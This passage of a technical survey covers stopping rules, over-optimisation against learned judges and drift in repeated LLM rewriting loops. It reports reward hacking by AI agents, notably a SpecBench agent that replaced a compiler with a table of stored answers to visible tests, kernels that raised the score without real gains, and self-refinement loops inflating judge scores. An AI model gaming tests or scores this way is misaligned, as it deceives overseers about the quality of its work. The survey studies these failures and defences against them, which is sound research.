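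The two assumptions came from curves fitted to the first 50 tasks, so they may not hold for other kinds of work. The calculation also assumes that the next score depends only on the best score so far, not on how many rounds have failed to improve it. That is doubtful for a rewriter that gets stuck. In the word-count experiments by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, runs that had produced only repeated drafts for four rounds rarely succeeded later. A threshold rule would keep such a run going until the cap, so it also needs a check for repeated drafts.

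The result depends most on a trustworthy score. EffiBench scores programs by running them, but a fast program with a bug that the tests miss would still score well. If a judge makes random errors, the rule can stop on a score that is high only by chance. Suppose that, in the earlier example, all the drafts are equally good and the scores vary between 0 and 1 only because of the judge's errors. The loop would still make five attempts on average and return a draft with an average score of 0.9, but that draft would be no better than the others. Stopping earlier can also limit over-optimisation, in which the score rises but the true quality doesn't.

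### Stopping when the text settles

A stopping test that compares successive drafts doesn't need a judge. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. They counted an abstract as settled when two rewrites in a row each changed less than 2% of the characters and changed the word count by less than 3%.

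All 50 abstracts stopped changing, after an average of 2.4 rewrites with the model's usual randomness and 1.4 with randomness at its lowest setting. The instruction to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal probably helped.

When the model samples at random, an exact copy is weaker evidence that the rewriter has stopped making changes. With the usual randomness, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 56% were unchanged in the tenth rewrite. Some must therefore have started changing again after an exact repeat. Most of these late changes were small, so stopping at the first repeat would have lost little.

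Shrivastava tested a similar rule on questions that require facts from several documents. One model wrote an answer, a critic commented on it, and the model revised it, for up to six rounds. Software converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between consecutive embeddings. The loop stopped when this distance was below 0.06 twice in a row.

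To compare stopping rules fairly, Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each question once and then applied every rule to the same drafts. Differences between the rules could then not come from luck in the writing. These are the results for the 60 test questions, with quality measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
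|---|---|---|---|
| Always one draft | 1.0 | -86% | +0.030 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | -53% | +0.001 |
| Meaning no longer changing | 3.9 | -38% | -0.004 |
| All signals, with a judge in every round | 2.4 | +129% | -0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Ending the loop when the drafts stopped changing in meaning saved 38% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) with no detectable loss of quality, though the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than 0.02. A single draft did at least as well as six and used far fewer tokens, so it was best not to run the loop on these questions. Shrivastava notes that the answers are short and often need only one draft. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also served as writer, critic and judge, and a stronger critic might have made revision more useful.

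The version that used every signal stopped earliest among the adaptive rules but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds. It called the judge after every draft to see whether quality was still rising, and these calls used far more tokens than stopping early saved. A loop that already judges every draft, as the airline's does, would need few extra tokens to use the scores to decide when to stop.

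The last row of the table comes from an oracle, which picks the highest-scoring round for each question after all rounds have been scored. Shrivastava concludes that much better drafts exist and that the open problem is to find them. But the table reports the same judge's scores that the oracle used to pick the rounds, so part of the gain comes from picking drafts the judge happened to overrate. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest score would produce a gain of about 0.115 by chance. The real drafts probably differ in quality, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. A held-out judge would give a better estimate.

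The measure of change also affects when the loop stops. The answer to one yes-or-no question, about whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera of plants, grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds. In the last round it became 47% longer, but the embedding distance from the previous version was only 0.007, so the rule treated it as unchanged. The word-count test that Wu, Xu and colleagues used would have kept the loop running. For the airline, embedding distance might also fail to reflect a small change with large consequences, such as replacing "may" with "will".

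### Does rewriting converge?

Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, offer a mathematical reason to expect rewriting to settle. They assume that rewriting is a contraction, meaning that each round brings the text closer to some final version by at least a fixed proportion, apart from random variation. If ρ is the share of the distance that remains after a rewrite and σ limits the random part, then:

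```
average distance after t rewrites  ≤  ρ^t × (starting distance) + σ(1 - ρ^t)/(1 - ρ)
```

Since ρ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second approaches a fixed level, so the size of each change should fall quickly and then level off. The researchers suggest stopping when the first term is smaller than that fixed level, because further changes are then mostly random.

They apply this to the curve that Wu, Xu and colleagues fitted to the abstracts. The curve implies that each rewrite removed about 60% of the remaining distance. On those figures, the random part is larger than the shrinking part from about the fourth rewrite onward.

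Shrivastava originally claimed that the writer and critic formed a contraction too, but dropped the claim for lack of proof. In the test data, the distance between consecutive drafts fell on average, but it fell at every step in only about 5% of runs. Random variation could explain this even if the contraction assumption were true. But a stopping rule has to work on single runs instead of averages, which is a good reason to wait for two small changes in a row before stopping.

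Neither study tests contraction directly. Smaller and smaller changes in one run don't show that different starting drafts would converge to the same text. Wu, Yu and Yin propose to test for contraction by rewriting several drafts of the same text and measuring whether they become more alike.

A loop that has really converged can still give a wrong answer. In another experiment, Wu, Yu and Yin had a model revise its own code for ten rounds to fix two real software bugs, with five runs for each bug. The code settled into versions that ran but passed only 14% of the hidden tests for one bug and 40% for the other. More rounds, or general requests to improve the code, did not change these figures. For the second bug, when the model was given an explanation of the underlying cause, its code passed every test in all five runs, while an error report alone raised the average only to 52%. The researchers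 chose these bugs partly because they showed such a contrast, so the results can't be used to estimate how common that contrast is.

If a draft has nearly stopped changing but the classifier hasn't accepted it, the loop should use new feedback, a different rewriter or the fallback, just as it should when the rewriter returns an exact copy.

### Accepting a rewrite only if it scores no worse

A loop can also compare each rewrite with the draft it would replace. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses this comparison to make a model's advice match its stated values. For each request for advice, GPT-4o first stated whether its answer should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on ten values, such as security and tradition. A judge then read the advice, classified it on the same ten values and counted the matches. If any values didn't match, one model planned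 a repair and another carried it out.

The system accepted the rewrite only if it had at least as many matches as the current draft. Otherwise it kept the current draft and stopped. It also stopped when all ten values matched or when it reached the cap of one or two rewrites. This rule is greedy because it never accepts a lower score to reach a better one later. It can therefore get stuck when fixing one fault temporarily creates another, as in the graph-colouring puzzles.

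| | Original advice | At most one rewrite | At most two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stated values, where 1 is perfect | 0.451 | 0.539 | 0.577 |
| How often people preferred it to the original, ignoring ties | | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The judge's measure of agreement rose with each rewrite. People who compared the advice with the stated values, without knowing which version was which, also preferred the rewritten advice, but the second rewrite did not increase their preference. It fell slightly, which could easily be chance with about 60 comparisons for each version. The first row is weaker evidence than the second because the judge that accepted the rewrites also measured the results.

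Another version repaired the model's written reasoning first and accepted the resulting advice if at least 70% of the values matched. If the match was still below 70%, the system rewrote the advice directly. Agreement was 0.533 with one repair attempt and 0.521 with two. This version lacked the rule against accepting a lower score, but it also differed in other ways, so the rule may not explain the difference.

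Rakshit and colleagues write that the greedy rule prevents the advice from getting worse than the original. The rule guarantees this only for the judge's count of matching values, so a rewrite that keeps the same count but omits a useful warning would replace the better draft. Requiring a strictly higher score would prevent this. The airline could likewise keep the older reply unless the new one fixes a fault that the classifier found.

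## What happens when outputs are optimised against a learned judge

A loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft favours both good drafts and drafts that the judge overrates, and more attempts give it more chances to find either kind. Over-optimisation begins when true quality stops rising with the score. It can also happen when a robot's software scores several possible actions and carries out the highest-scoring one.

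### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the airline's generator writes 16 replies to the same customer and the software sends the one with the highest score. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an error by the judge. Let quality and error vary independently from reply to reply, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve, also called Gaussian) with a standard deviation of 1. Then:

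```
spread of the scores:         √(1² + 1²) = 1.41
best of 16 normal draws:      1.77 standard deviations above average
winner's lead in score:       1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5
winner's lead in quality:     2.5 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.25
```

The last line halves the lead because quality and error have equal variance. In general, the share of the lead that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the winner would lead by 3.5 points in score but only 0.9 in quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

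In the Gaussian case, more attempts never lower true quality. With 1,000 replies, the winner is 4.6 points above the average reply in score and 2.3 points above it in quality, so an operator who knew the variances could estimate the gain in quality by halving the lead in score.

This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that earns it 20 extra points from the judge, whatever its quality. Among 16 replies the phrase seldom appears, and the average true gain is 1.23. Among 1,000 replies it appears at least once 63% of the time. A reply with the phrase then wins, and if only one reply has it, the winner is on average no better than a reply picked at random. The average true gain falls to 0.97, so the airline would do better with 16 replies.

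When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, sampling more drafts keeps turning up larger errors. Beyond some number of drafts, the highest score nearly always comes from one enormous error rather than from good quality plus a moderate error. The highest-scoring draft is then, on average, no better than a random one if the errors are unrelated to quality, and worse if the largest errors occur mainly in bad drafts.

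### How hard a loop pushes

To measure this pressure, researchers compare the outputs that a system delivers with those that the generator would have written in one attempt. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL = average, over delivered outputs, of log(new probability / old probability)
```

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a value of 0 means that the loop has changed nothing.

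If a loop resamples until a fixed, deterministic classifier accepts, and the classifier accepts a share a of all drafts, then each rejected draft drops to probability zero and each accepted one becomes 1/a times as likely as before. The logarithm of that ratio is log(1/a) for every delivered output, so the average is also log(1/a). At an acceptance rate of 10%, the shift is 2.3 nats.

Best-of-n, which draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, has a similar formula. Let u be the share of the generator's possible drafts that score below the winner. The winner's u has the probability density n × u^(n-1), and the average of log u is -1/n, so:

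```
KL = log n + (n - 1) × (-1/n) = log n - (n - 1)/n
```

For 16 drafts this is about 1.8 nats. It is an upper limit, because tied scores make the shift smaller.

Optimisation pressure grows slowly with the number of drafts, to 5.9 nats for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Best-of-16 selection can make a draft at most 16 times as likely, so an exploit that the generator writes once in a million drafts would reach at most 16 customers in a million.

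The pressure also differs between prompts. In the earlier retry example, the classifier accepted 86.5% of drafts on easy prompts and 27% on hard ones, so the shift is 0.15 nats on an easy prompt and 1.3 nats on a hard one.

Rewriting has no such simple limit, because the rewriter doesn't draw from the generator's original distribution. Its prompt contains the judge's objections, so it can produce text that the generator would almost never write. If the feedback makes the rewriter always use a phrase that the generator uses once in a million drafts, a single rewrite shifts the output by at least 13.8 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2.7 million drafts to shift it as far. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found that models discovered ways to game a task when they reflected on their scores. One of those models never found these ways in 10,000 independent attempts.

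KL measures how far the outputs have moved, which is only loosely related to harm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that the judge's average overestimate can grow by at most the full range of its errors multiplied by √(KL/2). At 1.8 nats, this limit is 96% of the range, so it rules out almost nothing.

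### When true quality turns down

Human ratings of thousands of drafts are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then selected answers with a smaller model and scored them with the gold one. As the number of drafts rose, the smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

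```
true gain = d × (α - β × d),   where d = √KL
```

Here α measures the early gain and β the later damage. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the peak came at 16 drafts, the gain would be gone at about 4,200. The researchers chose the curve using up to 1,000 drafts, and it also fitted a later test with up to 60,000.

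Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to outputs that differ from the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length when it no longer improves the answer. Purely Gaussian error cannot produce the decline. Larger judges and more training data reduced it, while a larger generator made little difference.

The models in that study are now outdated, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated its design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. They trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest true gain each judge achieved at any number of drafts. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each further improvement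 required many times more data. The pattern held with a third of the labels reversed at random.

A curve based on log M fitted the smallest judge's results almost as well. The researchers added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the variety of prompts may matter as much as the number of comparisons.

Their mathematical model also limits how hard a loop can usefully push. If σ is the spread in true quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

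```
true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))
```

With 20 relevant comparisons (pM = 20), the second term is 3.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 110 drafts. More drafts don't raise the limit after that. With real judges, improvement may stop much earlier. The experiments also used a gold model rather than people.

Khalaf and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, true quality with best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows. The decline is therefore only one of four possible patterns: quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

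A simple example shows where the turning point comes from. Suppose the judge ranks all possible drafts from 0 to 1, and a draft's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 5% are worthless drafts that exploit the judge:

| Number of drafts | Winner's average rank | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

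Four drafts are best. With 16, the customer gets a worse reply on average than with one, although the winner ranks higher.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for finding this turning point. It takes a sample of drafts that have both a judge's score and a true score, converts the judge's scores to ranks, and calculates how average true quality changes with n. The best n is where that change is zero. In tests that used small judges and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true scores, choosing n this way avoided the decline. When a judge's scores consistently conflicted with the larger model's, the best choice was not to select among the drafts.

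The method needs true scores at least once. These can come from people or from a model that is too expensive to use on every draft, but that model is still a learned judge and has the same problem, even if it is more accurate. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 drafts will probably be missing from a calibration sample of 1,000.

### Where the judge's mistakes lie

Wahi compares three ways to optimise against a judge: using its scores as a training reward to change a model's weights, selecting among outputs, and editing a prompt. The paper reports no new experiments with language models. Instead, it works through a case with five possible outputs whose probabilities and true values are known. In one version, the judge overrates two rare, low-quality outputs. In the other, it overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Wahi's numbers give these average true values:

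| Method | Judge overrates rare outputs | Judge overrates the commonest output |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best of 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Largest prompt change allowed | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the judge rarely overrates an output, picking the draft it scores highest helps until there are enough drafts to regularly include an overrated one. Picking from even a few drafts does harm if the judge overrates a common kind of output, so a low cap on attempts protects only against the rare mistakes.

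The prompt change did less harm than heavy selection in the first version because Wahi modelled it with a formula that could shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. Nothing guarantees that changes to real prompts are limited in this way. Restricting the number of edits or words doesn't restrict the change in behaviour, since one short instruction can affect every answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an earlier paper by Wahi, describes a prompt optimiser that learned which words its judge favoured.

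### Scores that come from software

Loops can also exploit scores that don't come from a learned judge. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which AI agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 and made up to 100 rounds of changes. The score measured the kernel's speed on its own, but the goal was to speed up the training of a complete model that used it.

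In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster but training did not. The share of tasks with a better score exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers call all these cases reward hacking, but some may be harmless, since a faster kernel might make no measurable difference if it accounts for little of the training time. Even so, the later rounds mostly improved the score without a real gain.

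Asking the agents to look for this problem had mixed results. In one version, an agent reviewed its own history whenever its score beat the previous best. The rate of score-only gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of tasks, which involved algorithms for problems such as scheduling.

The main *SpecBench* study asked agents to build 30 larger programs, including databases and compilers. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. In one run, an agent built a C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the candidate with the highest visible score,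 so it chose the table over the compiler.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked on their own but failed when combined, so the gap between visible and hidden results partly reflects the difficulty of the task. More search did not reliably close the gap.

Adding visible tests of combined features helped on some tasks. The gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for one database, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other programs.

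### Over-optimisation within a conversation

A rewriting loop can over-optimise without changing the model's weights, because each new prompt contains the results of earlier attempts. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite Twitter posts to attract more engagement. As engagement rose, the posts became more toxic, according to simulated readers. Even a perfect measure of engagement would have missed this harm, because it would not have included toxicity.

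In the post experiment, the loop damaged a quality that the judge did not measure. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge also becomes unreliable on the qualities it does measure. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, a language model scored the essay and suggested improvements, then took the role of author and rewrote it. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

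Human raters used the same instructions as the judge, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people rated each version of an essay. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so raters could not tell that an essay was supposed to have improved.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall scores rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings of its outputs rose in the later rounds.

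The same model also scored each essay separately, without the earlier conversation. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore depended on the conversation, not just on using a language model as judge.

They then varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see:

| Rounds visible to author and judge | Gap between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores |
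|---|---|
| One each | Clear |
| Three each | Larger |
| One for one role, three for the other | Not statistically significant |

A longer history alone did not cause the gap, since in the unequal settings one role saw more than it did in the setting with one round each. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the instructions in the same way. But with only 23 essays, a gap that is not statistically significant could still be real.

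Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, but newer programming studies still find the problem in recent models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results as feedback and reports considerable in-context reward hacking even in the latest ones. The problem may still lessen as models improve, as GPT-4's better results suggest. In *SpecBench*, which included agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, but none eliminated them. Neither study used human raters, so they don't show how current models behave when they rewrite prose for a judge.

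### Defences and their limits

A held-out judge can reveal over-optimisation, because the loop's own score will rise faster than the held-out one, but it cannot prevent it. In the Gaussian example, a held-out judge with independent errors would on average measure the winner's lead as 1.25, its true value. If the held-out judge's errors had a correlation of 0.6 with those of the loop's judge, the average would be 2.0. The held-out judge also stops being independent if the company keeps adjusting the loop until the held-out score improves. Wahi therefore suggests reserving a final set of test cases that nobody uses during development.

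Separating the judge's context from the rewriter's is easy, and the essay study gives some reason to do it. But the separate judge whose scores matched the human ones had no influence on the rewriting. If the loop had used its verdicts, the rewriter might have exploited its errors too. A judge without the history also cannot check whether a rewrite has dealt with an earlier objection, so a reasonable compromise is to give it the objection but not the rest of the conversation.

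Averaging the scores of several judges cancels some of their errors. With 16 drafts in the Gaussian example, a panel of four judges with independent errors raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.58. If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the gain reaches only 1.35, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 1.40. A system can also favour drafts that all the judges rate well over drafts that one judge rates extremely highly. Wahi warns that repeated optimisation against the same panel can still expose the mistakes its members share.

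Softer selection favours high-scoring drafts without always choosing the highest. Khalaf and colleagues study a version that picks each draft with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random when λ is 0 and the same as best-of-n when λ is very large. In a simulation where the judge was wrong only about its top 5% of drafts, a well-chosen λ raised true quality by about 10% over best-of-n once there were around 50 drafts to choose from.

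Choosing λ well again requires true scores, and softer selection loses some quality wherever the judge is right. Softer selection also works better with ranks than with raw scores, because if λ is 1 and the judge gives one draft 20 extra points, that draft will still win almost every time.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual drafts, on the assumption that a judge is least reliable when a draft differs from what it has seen before. They train a small network to predict the judge's internal representation of typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, and the system subtracts a penalty from its score. The researchers tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, mainly using one judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

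| Questions | Judge only, best number of drafts | Judge only, 512 drafts | Judge with penalty, 512 drafts | Penalty only, 512 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty more than reversed the decline. On the two harder sets, the system did better when it ignored the judge entirely and chose the most typical answer, because a penalty cannot fix a judge whose scores do more harm than good.

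The penalty on unusual answers can reject a good reply to an unusual request. For the airline, it might favour a standard apology over a specific and useful reply. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. On one question, the answer the judge scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the expected format from 976th place to first.

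Capping the number of attempts is the simplest defence and also saves money. But it gives up real improvements if the judge is accurate, and it does little against exploits that are already common. In a rewriting loop, even one attempt can change the text a lot. A company cannot find the right cap by waiting for the judge's score to level off, because true quality may already be falling by then. The airline would need staff to rate a sample of replies from each attempt, without seeing the judge's scores, and then set the cap where their ratings stop improving.

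## How repeated rewriting changes meaning and style

When models fix faults, they also make other changes, and over several rewrites these can add up to drift, a gradual, unrequested change in content or style.

Unlike over-optimisation, drift can happen even if the classifier never makes a mistake and no score rises. It requires only a rewriter that favours certain words and sentence patterns, and a text with qualities that no check protects. To separate the two effects, researchers can run a rewriter repeatedly without any classifier or score and treat any unrequested change as drift.

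### An apology rewritten three times

In this constructed example, an airline manager writes to passengers after a foggy night. The classifier checks three rules: the message must not promise payment, must tell passengers how to claim, and must have at most 30 words. It reports one broken rule at a time.

| Version | Text | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Honestly, last night was rotten. Fog was probably to blame for most of the delays, and 347 of you missed a connection. I'm gutted, and we'll put it right. | "We'll put it right" could be a promise of payment |
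| Rewrite 1 | Last night was difficult. Fog was probably to blame for most of the delays, and about 350 of you missed a connection. I'm sorry. Our staff will review each claim. | Does not say how to claim |
| Rewrite 2 | Last night was difficult. Fog caused most of the delays, and about 350 passengers missed a connection. I'm sorry. Please use the claims form, and our staff will review each claim. | Has 31 words |
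| Rewrite 3 | Fog caused significant delays last night, and hundreds of passengers missed connections. We apologise for the inconvenience. Please use the claims form, and our staff will review each claim. | None |

Each rewrite fixes the fault it targeted, and the last version passes every check. But the rewrites also removed "probably", so the airline now states as fact that fog caused the delays, which could matter when passengers claim compensation. The word limit doesn't explain this cut, since the final version has 29 words and had room for "probably". The rewrites also changed 347 to "hundreds" and removed the manager's voice.

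Even a small risk of losing a detail adds up quickly over repeated rewrites. Suppose a text contains ten details, and each has an independent 95% chance of surviving each rewrite. The chance that all ten survive is 60% after one rewrite (0.95^10) but only 21% after three (0.95^30).

### Changes after a single rewrite

Current models change a writer's style considerably in one pass. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One prompt asked the model to improve the story and keep its meaning, another also asked it to preserve the author's voice, and a third asked only for a rewrite.

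All three models changed the text in the same direction on each of 13 measures of style. The rewrites had fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking the models to keep the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't reverse them. The request did more to stop the models from adding literary flourishes than from removing contractions.

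Embedding similarity, a common automatic check, would miss most of these changes. Van Nuenen found that rewrites had an average similarity to their originals of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But software that matched rewrites to their sources by style was right for only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and did little better than chance for the other two models.

Meaning can also change in a single pass. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before chatbots were widespread. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert, and the researchers gave three models the same first drafts and comments. The students' revisions were smaller than the models' and went in varied directions. The models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction,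 even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for these cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the comparison. It also deleted "perhaps".

The loss of usefulness that Verma and colleagues measured after a single dedicated rewrite may be partly drift of this kind.

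### Long chains of translation and paraphrase

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles, each 100 to 200 words long. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the individual facts in the new version against the original.

In one chain of translations through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B started with a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

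The choice of language made a large difference. On the news articles, Llama lost facts 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B lost them 5.4 times as fast. In the most complicated chain, which mixed the two models and used four other languages, nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds. Only 5.4% of the facts in the text still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% did after 100.

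Translation adds errors that a repair loop would not, so the researchers also asked models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving their full meaning. The wording quickly diverged from the original. Factual accuracy declined more steadily, and the decline had not clearly stopped by the hundredth round.

Other properties do tend to settle. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models. At each step, the model rephrased the text, continued it or took inspiration from it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

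```
final value    = I + s × starting value
settling point = I / (1 - s)
strength       = 1 - s
```

The settling point is an attractor, a state towards which the process moves from many starting points. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.7, the attractor for length is 1,000 characters and its strength is 0.3, meaning that each chain removes 30% of the distance to the attractor. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,700 over one chain, and a text of 400 would grow to 580.

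Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Rephrasing produced weaker attraction than the two freer tasks. The position of an attractor also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Testing only one rewrite can be misleading. When the models were asked to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

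Wording can also settle into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The versions often alternated between two similar forms. In one case, GPT-4o-mini switched between saying the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection". By then, the original phrase "steamrolling the opposition" had become "dominating the minority".

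To measure these cycles, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means the two are always identical. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on the sentences. On longer paragraphs, repeated polishing, which is closer to what a repair loop does, scored 0.86. The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between models or prompts. A stopping rule that compares only consecutive drafts would miss such a cycle, so the software should also compare each draft with the one two rounds earlier.

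In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that chains of repeated rephrasing entered short cycles mainly when the model always chose the most probable next word. With random sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences over 50 rounds and 104 to 163 over 500 rounds. In the last 50 of those 500 rounds, at least two-thirds of the chains still produced a sentence they had not produced before.

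Differences in method explain much of the difference between Wang and colleagues' results and those of Geng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which makes repetition more likely. They also counted similar sentences as a partial match, while Geng and colleagues counted only exact copies. Counting only exact copies misses cases where a chain keeps producing new sentences that are all close variations on the same few forms.

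### Programs and disturbed loops

Code also returns to familiar forms when models rewrite it repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), language models changed a small program 300 times in a row. The researchers accepted every valid change, so no judge or score influenced the direction of the changes. They recorded each program's structure, meaning its pattern of conditions and loops without details such as "turn left".

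One experiment used 50 prompts and three starting programs to run 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so more than 93% of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. A standard method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 143 different structures per chain.

The number of structures depended heavily on the prompt and also varied between models. When asked for "exploratory modifications", the model produced 140 structures on average, but when asked for "a small mutation", it produced only 1.7. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single structure in some runs, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. These prompts were requests for change, while a repair prompt usually includes an instruction to preserve what works, so the numbers don't measure how often a repair would alter a program's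 structure. They do suggest that repeated requests for another version may bring back the same design.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested what happens when unrelated or misleading text enters a loop. GPT-4o-mini ran for 30 steps under three rules for building the next prompt: append each output to a transcript, replace the old text with the new output, or continue as a dialogue. Software grouped the outputs by similarity and checked whether a run with the added text ended in the same group as a run without it.

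Even without a disturbance, about 35% of paired runs in append mode ended in different groups. Anyone comparing two rewriters should therefore first measure how much two runs of the same rewriter differ.

In replace mode, inserted text almost always changed the result, but mostly because it became the new text. When the insertion appeared in the model's input for one step but did not replace the text, only 12% to 32% of runs ended in a different group. An ordinary repair loop also replaces the old draft with the new one, so a false statement that enters a draft becomes part of the text that the next rewrite is meant to preserve. Keeping more history can make an insertion more likely to have a lasting effect. In append mode, a 400-token insertion had a lasting effect in about 36% of runs when the system kept only the latest 12,000 characters, and in about half when it kept the full history,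 which included the insertion.

### Short loops and loops with a check

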